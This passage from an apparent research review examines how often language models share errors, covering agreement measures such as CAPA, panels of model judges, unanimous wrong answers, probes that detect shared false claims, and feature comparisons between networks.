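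Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option per question. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for more than 100 open-weight models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. Average CAPA rose with ability, which matches the result from the two leaderboards. Together, these results suggest that better models make more similar errors.

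However, CAPA does not adjust for the difficulty of individual questions. In the example above, suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. CAPA is then about 0.15, even though only difficulty connects their errors. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for independently written programs.

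Faulty answer keys could also make errors look more alike as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of four-option questions, and two models both choose the truly correct option on those questions. On all other questions their errors are independent, and they choose among the wrong options at random. If each model errs on 30% of these other questions, their answers match on 46% of the questions where both are marked wrong, and their CAPA is 0.05. If each errs on only 5%, the figures are 93% and 0.28. The better models make few real errors, so the faulty keys account for most of the errors they share. This example doesn't show that faulty keys caused the trend in either study, but neither measure can rule it out.

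Shared errors matter because developers often use one language model to grade another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. In the study by Goel and colleagues, nine judges graded written answers without an answer key. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the two graded models scored 41% and 51%, respectively. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for accuracy.

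### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much information a panel of nine model judges contains. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like the BERT runs described earlier, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli took the most common label for each pair as correct.

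The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the Kish formula, nine judges with this correlation carry as much information as 2.18 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent judges was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two similar datasets and a task of choosing the better of two responses. Rewording the prompt or changing the randomness of the answers barely changed it. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94.

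All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the sentence pairs, and this label was correct for 290 of them, or 90.9%. The odds that a unanimous label was correct were therefore 10 to 1, compared with about 2.5 to 1 for a label from the most accurate judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous.

Whether two judges came from the same company explained little of the correlation between them. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

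### Separating shared errors from hard questions

Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, and any judge is more likely to get these wrong. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and divided the pairs into three equal groups by difficulty. A simulation then gave each judge its actual error pattern within each group but made the judges vote independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right 72.0% of the time. Compared with a simulation that ignored difficulty, allowing for it explained only 6.8% of this gap. Using ten groups instead of three raised the share to 13.5%.

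Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty. This keeps the judge's error rate at each level of difficulty but removes any other link between its errors and those of the other judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people had agreed, the nine judges still carried only 2.67 effective votes.

These checks show that the judges share more errors than human disagreement would predict. But a question that is easy for people can be hard for every language model, perhaps because of an unusual phrase or a misleading overlap of words. Controlling for that requires knowing how hard each question is for language models in general, and the main evidence of that difficulty is how often models get the question wrong.

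The count of shared errors also depends on the answer key. On 51 of the 1,000 pairs, all nine judges disagreed with the most common human label. Of these, 36 were in the most disputed third, and on average 35% of people had chosen the judges' answer, so many of these answers may be defensible. But in about half of the 51, the judges answered "contradiction" when people had not, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. This suggests that the judges share a real tendency to label pairs as contradictions when they are not.

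### The comparison with people

Kohli reports that panels of people carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the language models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled human labels for each sentence pair and treating them as ten people's answers. The human figures imply an average error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same datasets.

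Labels drawn this way are independent once the sentence pair is fixed, so the human correlation comes entirely from some pairs being more disputed than others. That is a fair model of people picked at random from this crowd, but the answer key favors them because it is the crowd's own most common answer. If most people misread a sentence, their mistake counts as correct, and any model that reads it properly is marked wrong. The comparison therefore shows that the models' errors are more alike than people's when scored against the crowd's answers. Showing that people share fewer mistakes would require a key with independently established answers.

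### When every model is wrong

How far one can trust a unanimous answer depends partly on the all-wrong rate, the share of problems that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate directly, using 67 models from 21 developers that ranged from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. Chen left out models designed only for long reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options, every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

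Chen compared the share of problems that every model got wrong with a prediction based on how often each pair of models fails together. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on each problem and fails if the score is too low. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match the pairwise failure rates. The predicted share was about 2.3%, less than half the real one.

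No method that compares models only in pairs can guarantee a correct estimate of how often all the models are wrong. The table, adapted from Chen's proof, shows two invented four-question tests taken by the same three models.

| | Models that are wrong on test 1 | Models that are wrong on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | None | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | A and B | A |
| Question 3 | A and C | B |
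| Question 4 | B and C | C |
| Error rate of each model | 50% | 50% |
| Questions on which any given pair both fail | 25% | 25% |
| All-wrong rate | 0% | 25% |

On both tests, each pair of models fails together as often as two independent models would, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The tests can't be distinguished by error rates and correlations alone, but on one test at least one model is always right, while on the other all three fail on 25% of questions. Three fully independent models would all fail on 12.5%.

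Chen suggests that some problems defeat every model. Suppose this is true of a share s of problems, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability f. The all-wrong rate is then:

s + (1 − s) · fᵐ

If every model fails on 5% of problems (s) and each independently fails on 20% of the rest (f), two models both fail on 8.8% of problems, and ten all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%, whereas the rate predicted from the normal distribution keeps falling towards zero. In Chen's data, a simpler version of the normal-distribution prediction was accurate for pairs of models, but the rate at which all 67 models failed together was about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

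This comparison rests on a small number of problems. The predicted 2.3% is between seven and eight of the 330, so nine or ten faulty keys or grading mistakes among the 17 could account for the excess. Chen does not report checking those 17 problems individually. A test on competitive programming is less vulnerable to such errors, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader. In that test, 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems, or 7.9%, which is about 1.7 times the rate predicted from pairs but an even smaller number of failures.

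The format of a test also affects the all-wrong rate. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions without options, all 18 were wrong on the same ten, as graded by a panel of five language models. The smaller pool probably explains some of this difference, but multiple choice can also hide questions that no model knows how to answer, because a model can guess correctly. If 52 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all are wrong is about one in three million.

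The share of questions that every model gets wrong is only an upper limit on how often they all agree on a wrong answer, since they can give different wrong answers. Kohli's judges were all wrong on 51 sentence pairs but gave the same wrong label on only 29 of them. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions, many with ten options. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions, but they all chose the same wrong option on only one of them.

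### Forecasts, estimates and Colombian law

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events, taken from questions on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

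That conclusion is too strong for this measure. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the same outcome enters all three errors. Suppose several forecasters choose their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors will still correlate at 0.86. Calculating the correlation separately for events that did and did not happen would avoid the problem. Spiro's data do contain some evidence of a common bias, because all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

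Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, handle a similar problem more carefully. They had 15 open-weight models estimate 529 quantities that are hard to look up, and measured errors in powers of ten. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This trend alone would make their errors correlate, but after the researchers removed it, the errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. The questions were not multiple choice, so a tempting wrong option cannot explain the result. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

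In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't give the rate expected by chance, which depends on how the figure was calculated. Two models guessing among three wrong options would score 33% if the figure is the share of pairs that match, but 67% if it is the share of mistaken models that chose the most popular wrong option. The 87% is therefore not directly comparable with the 60% from Helm.

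Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability rather than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this part of the study measured simple agreement, which counts shared correct answers as well as shared errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, so the best models would group together even if their errors were unrelated.

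### Explanations that a survey can test

Faulty answer keys are the easiest explanation for shared errors to check, because experts can reread the questions. Bradley examined the seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. Six had an incorrect key or more than one correct option, so the models were probably right. These were extreme cases, and Bradley thinks the key is correct for most questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their questions and flagged 5.5% as possible key errors. Removing these changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause there.

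Other questions have a correct key but are unfair. In the Colombian study, all 15 models missed five questions. One required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. For the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific answer. These two look most like a shared weakness of the models.

Test questions that appeared in the training text are a less likely cause of shared errors, because a model that has seen a question and its answer key will usually get it right, but they can still distort the measures. CAPA rises if some questions are easy for every model because all of them have seen the answers, while the matching rate used by Kim and colleagues excludes questions that both models get right. If a leaked key is wrong, models that memorized it will be marked correct, and their shared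 error won't be counted. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. This method cannot identify questions that only one or two of the models had seen.

These comparisons only partly test whether hard questions explain shared errors. Kohli's controls suggest that human difficulty explains only a small part of the overlap, and the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer on questions both missed is less sensitive to difficulty than CAPA is. But tempting wrong options affect both measures. Comparing the models' wrong answers with people's on the same questions would help to show whether the temptation comes from the question or from something the models learned.

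### Explanations that require experiments

Shared training text, similar post-training and distillation (training on another model's outputs) are much harder to separate. Post-training is the later stage where developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Two companies' models may have all three in common, so similar errors in a survey don't show which of them is the cause.

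The surveys suggest that the most important causes of shared errors are not specific to one company. A shared developer adds only a few points to the matching rate on Helm, Kohli found only a small effect of model family, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs. Causes common to the whole industry, or arising from the questions themselves, would fit this pattern. The near-identical pair on Helm could result from distillation or an undisclosed common base model, but the answers alone do not show which.

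Spiro favors shared training text as the explanation, because the models' forecasting errors across topics resembled those that people made before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The correlation was 0.87, but it covers only five topics. For questions settled after the release it was −0.28, based on just 60 questions. The models' shared tendency to overestimate how often events happen could come from news coverage in the training text or from post-training that encourages helpful answers, and Spiro acknowledges that the study cannot separate the two.

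To isolate one cause of shared errors, researchers have to train models that differ only in that respect. Some of the experiments described earlier come closer to this. Bommasani's results suggest that shared training data is a cause, and those of Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining matters more than instruction data. But the two pretrained models they compared differed in architecture as well as text, so the result can't be attributed to the text alone.

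Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that training two image networks on different images from the same collection, rather than on the same images, raised their disagreement only from 30.7% to 34.8%. Each network was wrong about a third of the time, so they would have disagreed on at least 44% if their errors had been independent. Most of the overlap in their errors therefore remained. If language models behave similarly, two companies could train on entirely different web pages and still share many errors, because both sets of pages come from the same web.

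## Tests of agreement between language models as a sign of correctness

In tests from 2026, answers that agreed were right between 21% and 100% of the time, depending on the questions and on whether the answers came from different models or from one model asked repeatedly. Someone who sees several answers agree needs to know this rate, whereas the surveys counted how often models share mistakes.

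### Picking the answer that other models reach

The most favorable results come from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and the task was to pick a correct one. The usual method, self-consistency, picks the answer that appears most often among the twelve. Liu instead had three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve each problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions, then picked the Qwen solution whose answer matched the largest number of theirs.

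AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. Self-consistency was right on 11 of them (36.7%) and Liu's method on 17 (56.7%). Qwen had written no correct solution to the 13 that Liu's method missed. When Qwen scored its own solutions from 0 to 10, the solution it scored highest was right on only 9 problems. Liu also had the four models answer the problems directly. Their most common answer was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the most common of 32 answers from Qwen alone.

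The panel also did about as well as the best of four verifiers, which are models trained to recognize correct solutions. On MATH-500, the panel scored 96.6% and the best verifier scored 95.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 35.9% and 32.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the panel needed no labelled training data.

Agreement was also a useful sign of correctness for computer programs. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on about 25 test inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, the shared program passed further tests 95.2% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common version passed 52.9% of the time, though they disagreed on only 17 of 164 tasks.

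Some of the gain on AIME could come from adding models that are better at mathematics than Qwen. Liu therefore compared mixed panels with panels made of repeated samples from one model, keeping average accuracy equal. The mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points better on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised its score on AIME 2024 from 70% to 77%. In the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

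Models may also agree on a correct answer because they have all seen it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to forecast events whose outcomes were already known. Large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small ones, but only 8.9% better on events settled after every model's training data ended. Learned combinations of the forecasts still beat every individual model on those later events, so the benefit of combining models did not come from memory alone. The AIME 2024 problems were public long before Liu's models came out, so memory could account for some of the models' agreement on them.

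### The chance of a unanimous error

Liu gives a formula for how often M models will all agree on the same wrong answer. It uses the models' average accuracy a, the average correlation r between their errors, and the probability s that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. With k = 1/r − 1, the chance is:

sᴹ × [(1−a)k / k] × [((1−a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1−a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

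The first fraction is the chance that one model is wrong. Each later fraction is the chance that the next model is wrong too, given that all the earlier ones were. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time, with r = 0.3 and s = 0.5. The fractions are then 30%, 51%, 62% and 69%, so all four are wrong on 6.6% of problems. They all give the common wrong answer in one-sixteenth of those cases, or 0.41% of problems. If their errors were independent, they would all give it on 0.05% of problems.

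The result is very sensitive to s. If a wrong model gave the common wrong answer 90% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of a unanimous error would rise from 0.41% to 4.3%.

Like Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs, the formula assumes that problems vary in difficulty and that models err independently on problems of equal difficulty. It also assumes that each problem has only one common wrong answer. This assumption failed on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of questions with up to ten options, where the formula predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions but the actual figure was 14%. Liu then allowed several common wrong answers with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, and replaced sᴹ with the sum of their Mth powers, which lowered the prediction to 15.5%.

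Liu calls the formula parameter-free because nothing in it is adjusted to fit the observed agreement. But a, r and s all have to come from questions with known answers, so a developer with only unlabelled questions would have to assume that the values from another test still apply.

### Free answers and fixed options

The table shows how often Liu's four models all gave the same answer and how often that shared answer was wrong. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for unanimity, calculated from Liu's figures. This is the rate of unanimity when the models' most common answer was right, divided by the rate when it was wrong.

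| Test | Most common answer right | Unanimous | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Unanimous errors, as a share of all problems | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | about 10 |
| OlympiadBench (harder competitions) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 0% | 0% | no errors |
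| GPQA (science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 23% | 3.0% | about 6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 30% | 14.3% | 2.8 |

The four models gave unanimous answers to only 26 GPQA questions and were wrong on six of them, an error rate of 23%. This is the relevant rate for someone who has just seen a unanimous answer. Liu focuses on unanimous errors as a share of all problems, which is only 3% for GPQA and makes it look almost as safe as mathematics. On AIME, all 16 unanimous answers were correct, but a panel with a true error rate of 17% would get 16 in a row right about one time in twenty.

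AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes almost always give different answers. On multiple-choice tests, different mistakes can lead to the same answer. Suppose the options are 30, 40, 60 and 90, and three models wrongly calculate 38, 41 and 43. They would probably all choose 40, the closest option. Tempting wrong options also make models more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Chance matters much less, since four models guessing at random among nine wrong options would all choose the same one only once in 729 times.

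Models sometimes give the same wrong answer even when the answers are free-form. On GSM8K, about half of the panel's wrong majority answers were unanimous, a larger share than on any other test in the table. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this.

The GPQA test may also have used free-form answers. Liu describes the responses as letter choices, but the six unanimous errors include quantities with units and written descriptions. A free-form format would help explain why the panel was right on only 37% of the questions, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 63% on 48 four-option GPQA questions in another study. The 14% on MMLU-Pro may be too high as well. For half of those questions, none of Qwen's twelve answers counted as correct, which is unusual for a test with at most ten options and suggests that the grading missed some correct answers.

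Liu read the six unanimous GPQA errors. Two were correct answers in a different format from the key. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the key gave the same quantity per gram. The other three look like real errors with a common cause. In one, every model made the same mistaken assumption when counting a particle's revolutions in an accelerator and got 2,500 instead of 3,536.

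### One model agreeing with itself

Many systems measure agreement by asking one model the same question repeatedly, which is cheaper than using several models. But those answers all come from the same training. In Liu's tests, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from the same model, 0.52 for different Qwen models, and 0.47 for models from different companies.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed answers that 53 students on a graduate course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. On four-option GPQA questions, at least 80% of the full version's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of these cases, while the model's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases. High agreement was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the most common answer was right as when it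 was wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate, this ratio was about 1.6, and telling it to reason step by step raised the ratio to about 1.9.

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but more accurate, and 20% of its consistent answers were wrong.

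Even newer models make consistent mistakes. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,700 difficult multiple-choice questions with the options in eight orders. Of the answers that stayed the same in all eight orders, 17.8% to 21.5% were wrong, compared with roughly 28% to 44% of answers overall.

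They also tested models that score the options directly, without writing reasoning. One, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, answered each of the 1,700 questions the same way all eight times when the order of the options stayed fixed, and 887 of those answers were wrong. A model that always repeats its answer does so whether the answer is right or wrong, so its self-agreement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

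Unanimous answers can also be wrong more often when the questions are harder. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. On one standard set of exam questions, 100 of 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, the share was 79.0%.

Wang and colleagues then had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Depending on the test, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. A change is therefore a fairly good warning that the original answer was wrong, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

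Ding's data also allow a small comparison across companies. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. Random matching that preserved each model's preference for certain answer letters would have given 27% to 38%. Each comparison covers only 12 to 15 questions, some of which may have incorrect answer keys, but the results suggest that mistakes a model repeats with confidence can also recur in another company's model.

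### Two models that accept the same false claim

When one model checks another, an error escapes if both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple form of this, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and r is the correlation between these errors, they both accept a false claim with probability:

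p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1−p₁)) × √(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the covariance of the errors, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, this rises to 5%, and the weaker model catches none of the better model's errors. The correlation between their errors is then only 0.69, the highest possible with these error rates. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%. The rate of shared errors can therefore vary at least tenfold for the same two error rates, and more if the errors overlap less than independent ones would.

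Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of claims, covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one sentence implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The models answered yes or no without reasoning first, and some were old, such as GPT-J-6B from 2021. On average, a pair of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, partly because many models said "yes" too readily.

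They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal representation. The probes for two models accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time. The models' own answers did so 13.3% of the time, after the cutoff was adjusted so that the models said "yes" as often as the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. If errors had been independent, the rates would have been 5.4% for the probes and 9.3% for the answers, so correlation added about four points to each. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims.

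Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the probes' errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted changed little, from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. When the team left them out, the share still fell by less than a point with the first type and stayed at 8.4% with the second.

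Choosing models only because their errors are weakly correlated can increase the share of false claims that both accept. If two models each accept 5% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they both accept about 2.2%. Two models that each accept 15%, with a correlation of only 0.1, both accept 3.5%. In the experiments on simple facts, the least correlated pair of probes both accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

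### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one of the two is true, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of such cases is a guaranteed minimum for how often the models share a false claim.

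The check misses consistent errors. If both models say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, they are wrong, but their answers have the same pattern as those of two correct models, which say that 72 is larger than 61 and deny that it is smaller. Telling the two cases apart requires labels or further assumptions. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The check catches the six and misses the other four.

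The check exposed 71% to 98% of the errors that the models' own answers shared, depending on the type of claim. But it easily catches a model that says "yes" to almost everything, and with the adjusted cutoff the range was 30% to 78%. For the probes it was 5% to 77%. The lowest figure was on reading comprehension, where both probes had reversed the true and false claims in 73% of the shared errors. Training on both claims in each pair had made the probes more consistent, so their errors were harder to catch. A shortcut can also produce consistent errors. For example, a network that relies on the metal token could say that a healthy patient has pneumonia and also deny that the patient is healthy.

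Another approach is to rank the claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal representations. Its AUC was 0.82 on claims like those it had learned from and about 0.65 on other kinds. A detector that used only the better model scored slightly higher. A simpler score, which needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes, ranked claims by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. Its AUC was 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the probe. Confidence therefore tended to be lower on shared errors than on shared correct answers, but not reliably.

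### Why the results differ

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1, and for two equally accurate models Liu's formula becomes the same as the one from Gorbett and colleagues. This makes it possible to compare the effects of answer format, accuracy and correlation. The table shows how often an answer that two models share would be wrong, assuming that less common wrong answers never match.

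| Accuracy of each model | Error correlation | Yes-or-no question (s = 1) | One tempting wrong answer (s = 0.5) | Scattered wrong answers (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 26% | 8.1% | 0.35% |
| 70% | 0.3 | 22% | 6.5% | 0.28% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Halving the correlation between models' errors helps only a little, consistent with the small benefit of pairing models from different families. Accuracy matters more, and how widely wrong answers vary can matter most. Liu's best results come from competition problems with free-form answers, where models can be wrong in many different ways. Gorbett and colleagues used yes-or-no claims, on which any two wrong answers must match. Ding's results also differ because errors are most strongly correlated among repeated answers from one model.

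Agreement is harder to interpret on tasks that depend on judgment, because the correct answer may be in dispute. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that two human raters settled on. This suggests that the models shared a bias. But the raters had scored only about 0.59 with each other before discussing their differences, so the models matched the final labels about as well as the raters had first matched each other.

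All of these studies score final answers against a key, so they test whether agreed answers are correct, not whether the models rely on sound features. In one of the unanimous GPQA errors, all four models linked a line in a spectrum to its most familiar source in astronomy, hydrogen's 21-centimeter line. The same habit would probably lead to the right answer on most questions about such lines, and these studies would then count the models' agreement as a success.

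Shuffling the options comes closest to testing features, because it separates an answer's content from its position. In a test by Ding on 48 questions, shuffling reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 never changed an answer when the order was fixed, but when Song and colleagues changed the order, it gave a wrong answer at least once on 23.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly. GPT-6.1-sol did much better, staying correct in every order on 98.4% of the 487 questions that it and seven other models had all first answered correctly. Position cannot explain most of those answers, but the model could still have used other shortcuts that shuffling doesn't remove, such as telltale wording in the correct option.

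## Comparisons of what agreeing models compute inside

Researchers can also compare the numbers that models' layers produce on the way to an answer. If ten pneumonia networks contain the same internal feature, that feature could represent either the disease or the metal token, since networks that all detect the token would match inside too. An internal match therefore has the same weakness as a shared diagnosis.

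### Matching features between networks

Two networks with different starting weights have no natural correspondence between their neurons. One neuron in the first may compute what a dozen compute together in the second. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, therefore compared directions instead of neurons. They ran the same test images through every network and recorded the output of the last layer before classification. From these outputs they extracted 50 features per network using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They measured how strongly each feature of one network correlated with each feature of another across the images, ignoring the correlation's sign, and grouped strongly correlated features as one.

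The main collection had 20 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on a random 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 84.5%. The networks' 1,000 features fell into 680 groups. A few features appeared in many images, while most appeared in few. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared many features also made many of the same mistakes, while pairs that shared few features varied widely in how many mistakes they shared. This pattern was stronger in a collection of more than 20 networks with different architectures.

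The link between how common a feature is and how many networks learn it may partly result from how images were counted. An image counted as containing a feature if any network in the group responded strongly to it, so larger groups had more chances to count an image. If the link is real, features common in the training data are more likely to be widely learned, whether or not they are sound. For example, a token that lies beside every patient at one hospital may appear on more scans than any single sign of pneumonia.

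Correlation can also match different features. Suppose half of 1,000 scans show a cloudy patch, half show a token, and only ten scans show one without the other. If one network detects the patch and another detects the token, their features have a correlation of 0.98. The matching procedure would group them as one feature, although the patch is a sound feature and the token is a shortcut. The two features differ only on those ten scans, which barely affect the correlation.

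### Why disagreement can track error

Jiang, Baek and Kolter used their findings to explain why the rate at which two networks disagree is often about the same as each one's error rate, without assuming that the ensemble is calibrated. In their simplified two-class model, most inputs contain a few common features, and the others contain many rare ones. Each network learns a limited number of features and is more likely to learn the common ones. It answers correctly if it has learned at least one of the input's features, and otherwise guesses. When two networks both guess, they tend to guess alike if they have learned some of the same other features.

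Let u be the share of inputs on which a network has to guess, b the share on which two networks both have to guess, and z the probability that they then guess alike. Their formulas reduce to:

error = u/2

disagreement = u − z·b

With the team's starting values, u is 31%, b is 22% and z is 89%, which gives an error of 15.5% and a disagreement of 11.7%. The two rates would be equal only if z·b were half of u, which is not guaranteed. They diverged when the team changed only the number of rare features, but stayed close when it changed the numbers of common and rare features in proportion.

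They then tested this on real images. Merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, three or five larger ones should not change the balance of features much, and the gap between error and disagreement stayed at 4 to 5 percentage points. When they instead sorted the images into five groups by how blue they were, the gap ranged from 5 to 10 points. It was largest in the middle group, where the networks were wrong on 41% of images but disagreed on only 31%. The team suggests that the least blue images are more varied and contain more rare features, but that does not fully fit the larger gap in the middle group.

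In this model, disagreement comes mostly from rare features, which each network learns or misses by chance. A shortcut present in most of the training data would behave like a common feature, so it would seldom cause the networks to disagree.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks can also produce the same answers through different computations. The best-known example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles but seemed to combine them in two different ways.

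A "Clock" network adds the angles of the two numbers, like turning a clock hand. This requires multiplying parts of the two representations. A "Pizza" network averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the center through 2 o'clock. Every sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the center of the clock. For example, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, although their sums are different.

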